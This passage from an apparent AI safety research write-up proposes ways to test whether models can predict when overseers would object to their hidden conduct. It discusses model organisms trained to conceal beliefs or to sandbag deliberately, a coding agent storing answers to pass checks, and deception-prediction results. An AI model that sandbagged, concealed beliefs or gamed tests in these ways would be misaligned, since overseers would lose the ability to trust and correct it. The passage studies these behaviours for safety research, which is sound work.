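Researchers may want to include model organisms trained to hide something, which lets them know in advance what each model is supposed to hide. But the training may have taught a model only to give certain answers. If that model fails to predict that its overseers would object to its secret, the reason may be that it lacks the information that it has a secret.

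Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were meant to hide. Developers had trained one model to conceal a belief that the user was female, but it assumed the user was male in 23% of new situations. The developers who trained another group of models to underperform wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

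One remedy is to keep only the cases where the chain of thought shows the hidden belief. Cooney and colleagues did this, and *Telling FIBS* later selected lies in a similar way. Another remedy is to check that the belief affects unfamiliar tasks. When Cooney and colleagues gave new problems to models that deliberately failed at mathematics, the models reasoned about failing on purpose on 94% of them, including some disguised as ordinary questions.

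Selecting cases by their chain of thought favours secrets that are easy to read, so good results on these models might not carry over to models with better-hidden secrets. For a coding agent, researchers can often avoid this problem by using facts from its own session. If the agent wrote the file of stored answers and, when asked in a copy of the conversation, can correctly describe the file's contents, it has the fact it needs to predict the informed verdict.

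### Results for and against Christiano's claim

The combination of F and P matters more than either number alone:

| Result | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|
| Every model with F of at least 10% has P of at least 95%, with few false alarms | Strong support |
| A model has F of 30% and P of 70%, even after training on correct examples | Refutes the claim at that level of capability |
| P falls in the strongest models on the common set of plans | Counts against the claim that prediction improves with capability |
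| P falls only on each model's own plans | The ability hasn't declined, but the plans have become harder to judge |
| A model predicts immediate verdicts well and informed verdicts badly | Counts against the claim, because the model has a skill useful for deception without the protection |
| A model predicts objections from a neutral description but not from its own | Supports the claim about judging a described plan, but gives little protection in practice |

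Testing Christiano's claim that a rough model of the overseer is enough requires a separate comparison. Models would predict an overseer's verdicts twice, first with no information about that person and then with a record of their past decisions. If the record barely improved predictions about lies and attempts to avoid correction, the claim would hold for the cases he had in mind. It could hold even if the record greatly improved predictions about matters of taste, such as whether to delete old test files.

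Even after seeing all the facts, overseers may not understand what the agent did in some plans. Researchers should exclude these plans from P and report their number. If such plans made up 2% of the total for weak models and 40% for strong ones, a P of 99% for the strong models would cover only 60% of their plans.
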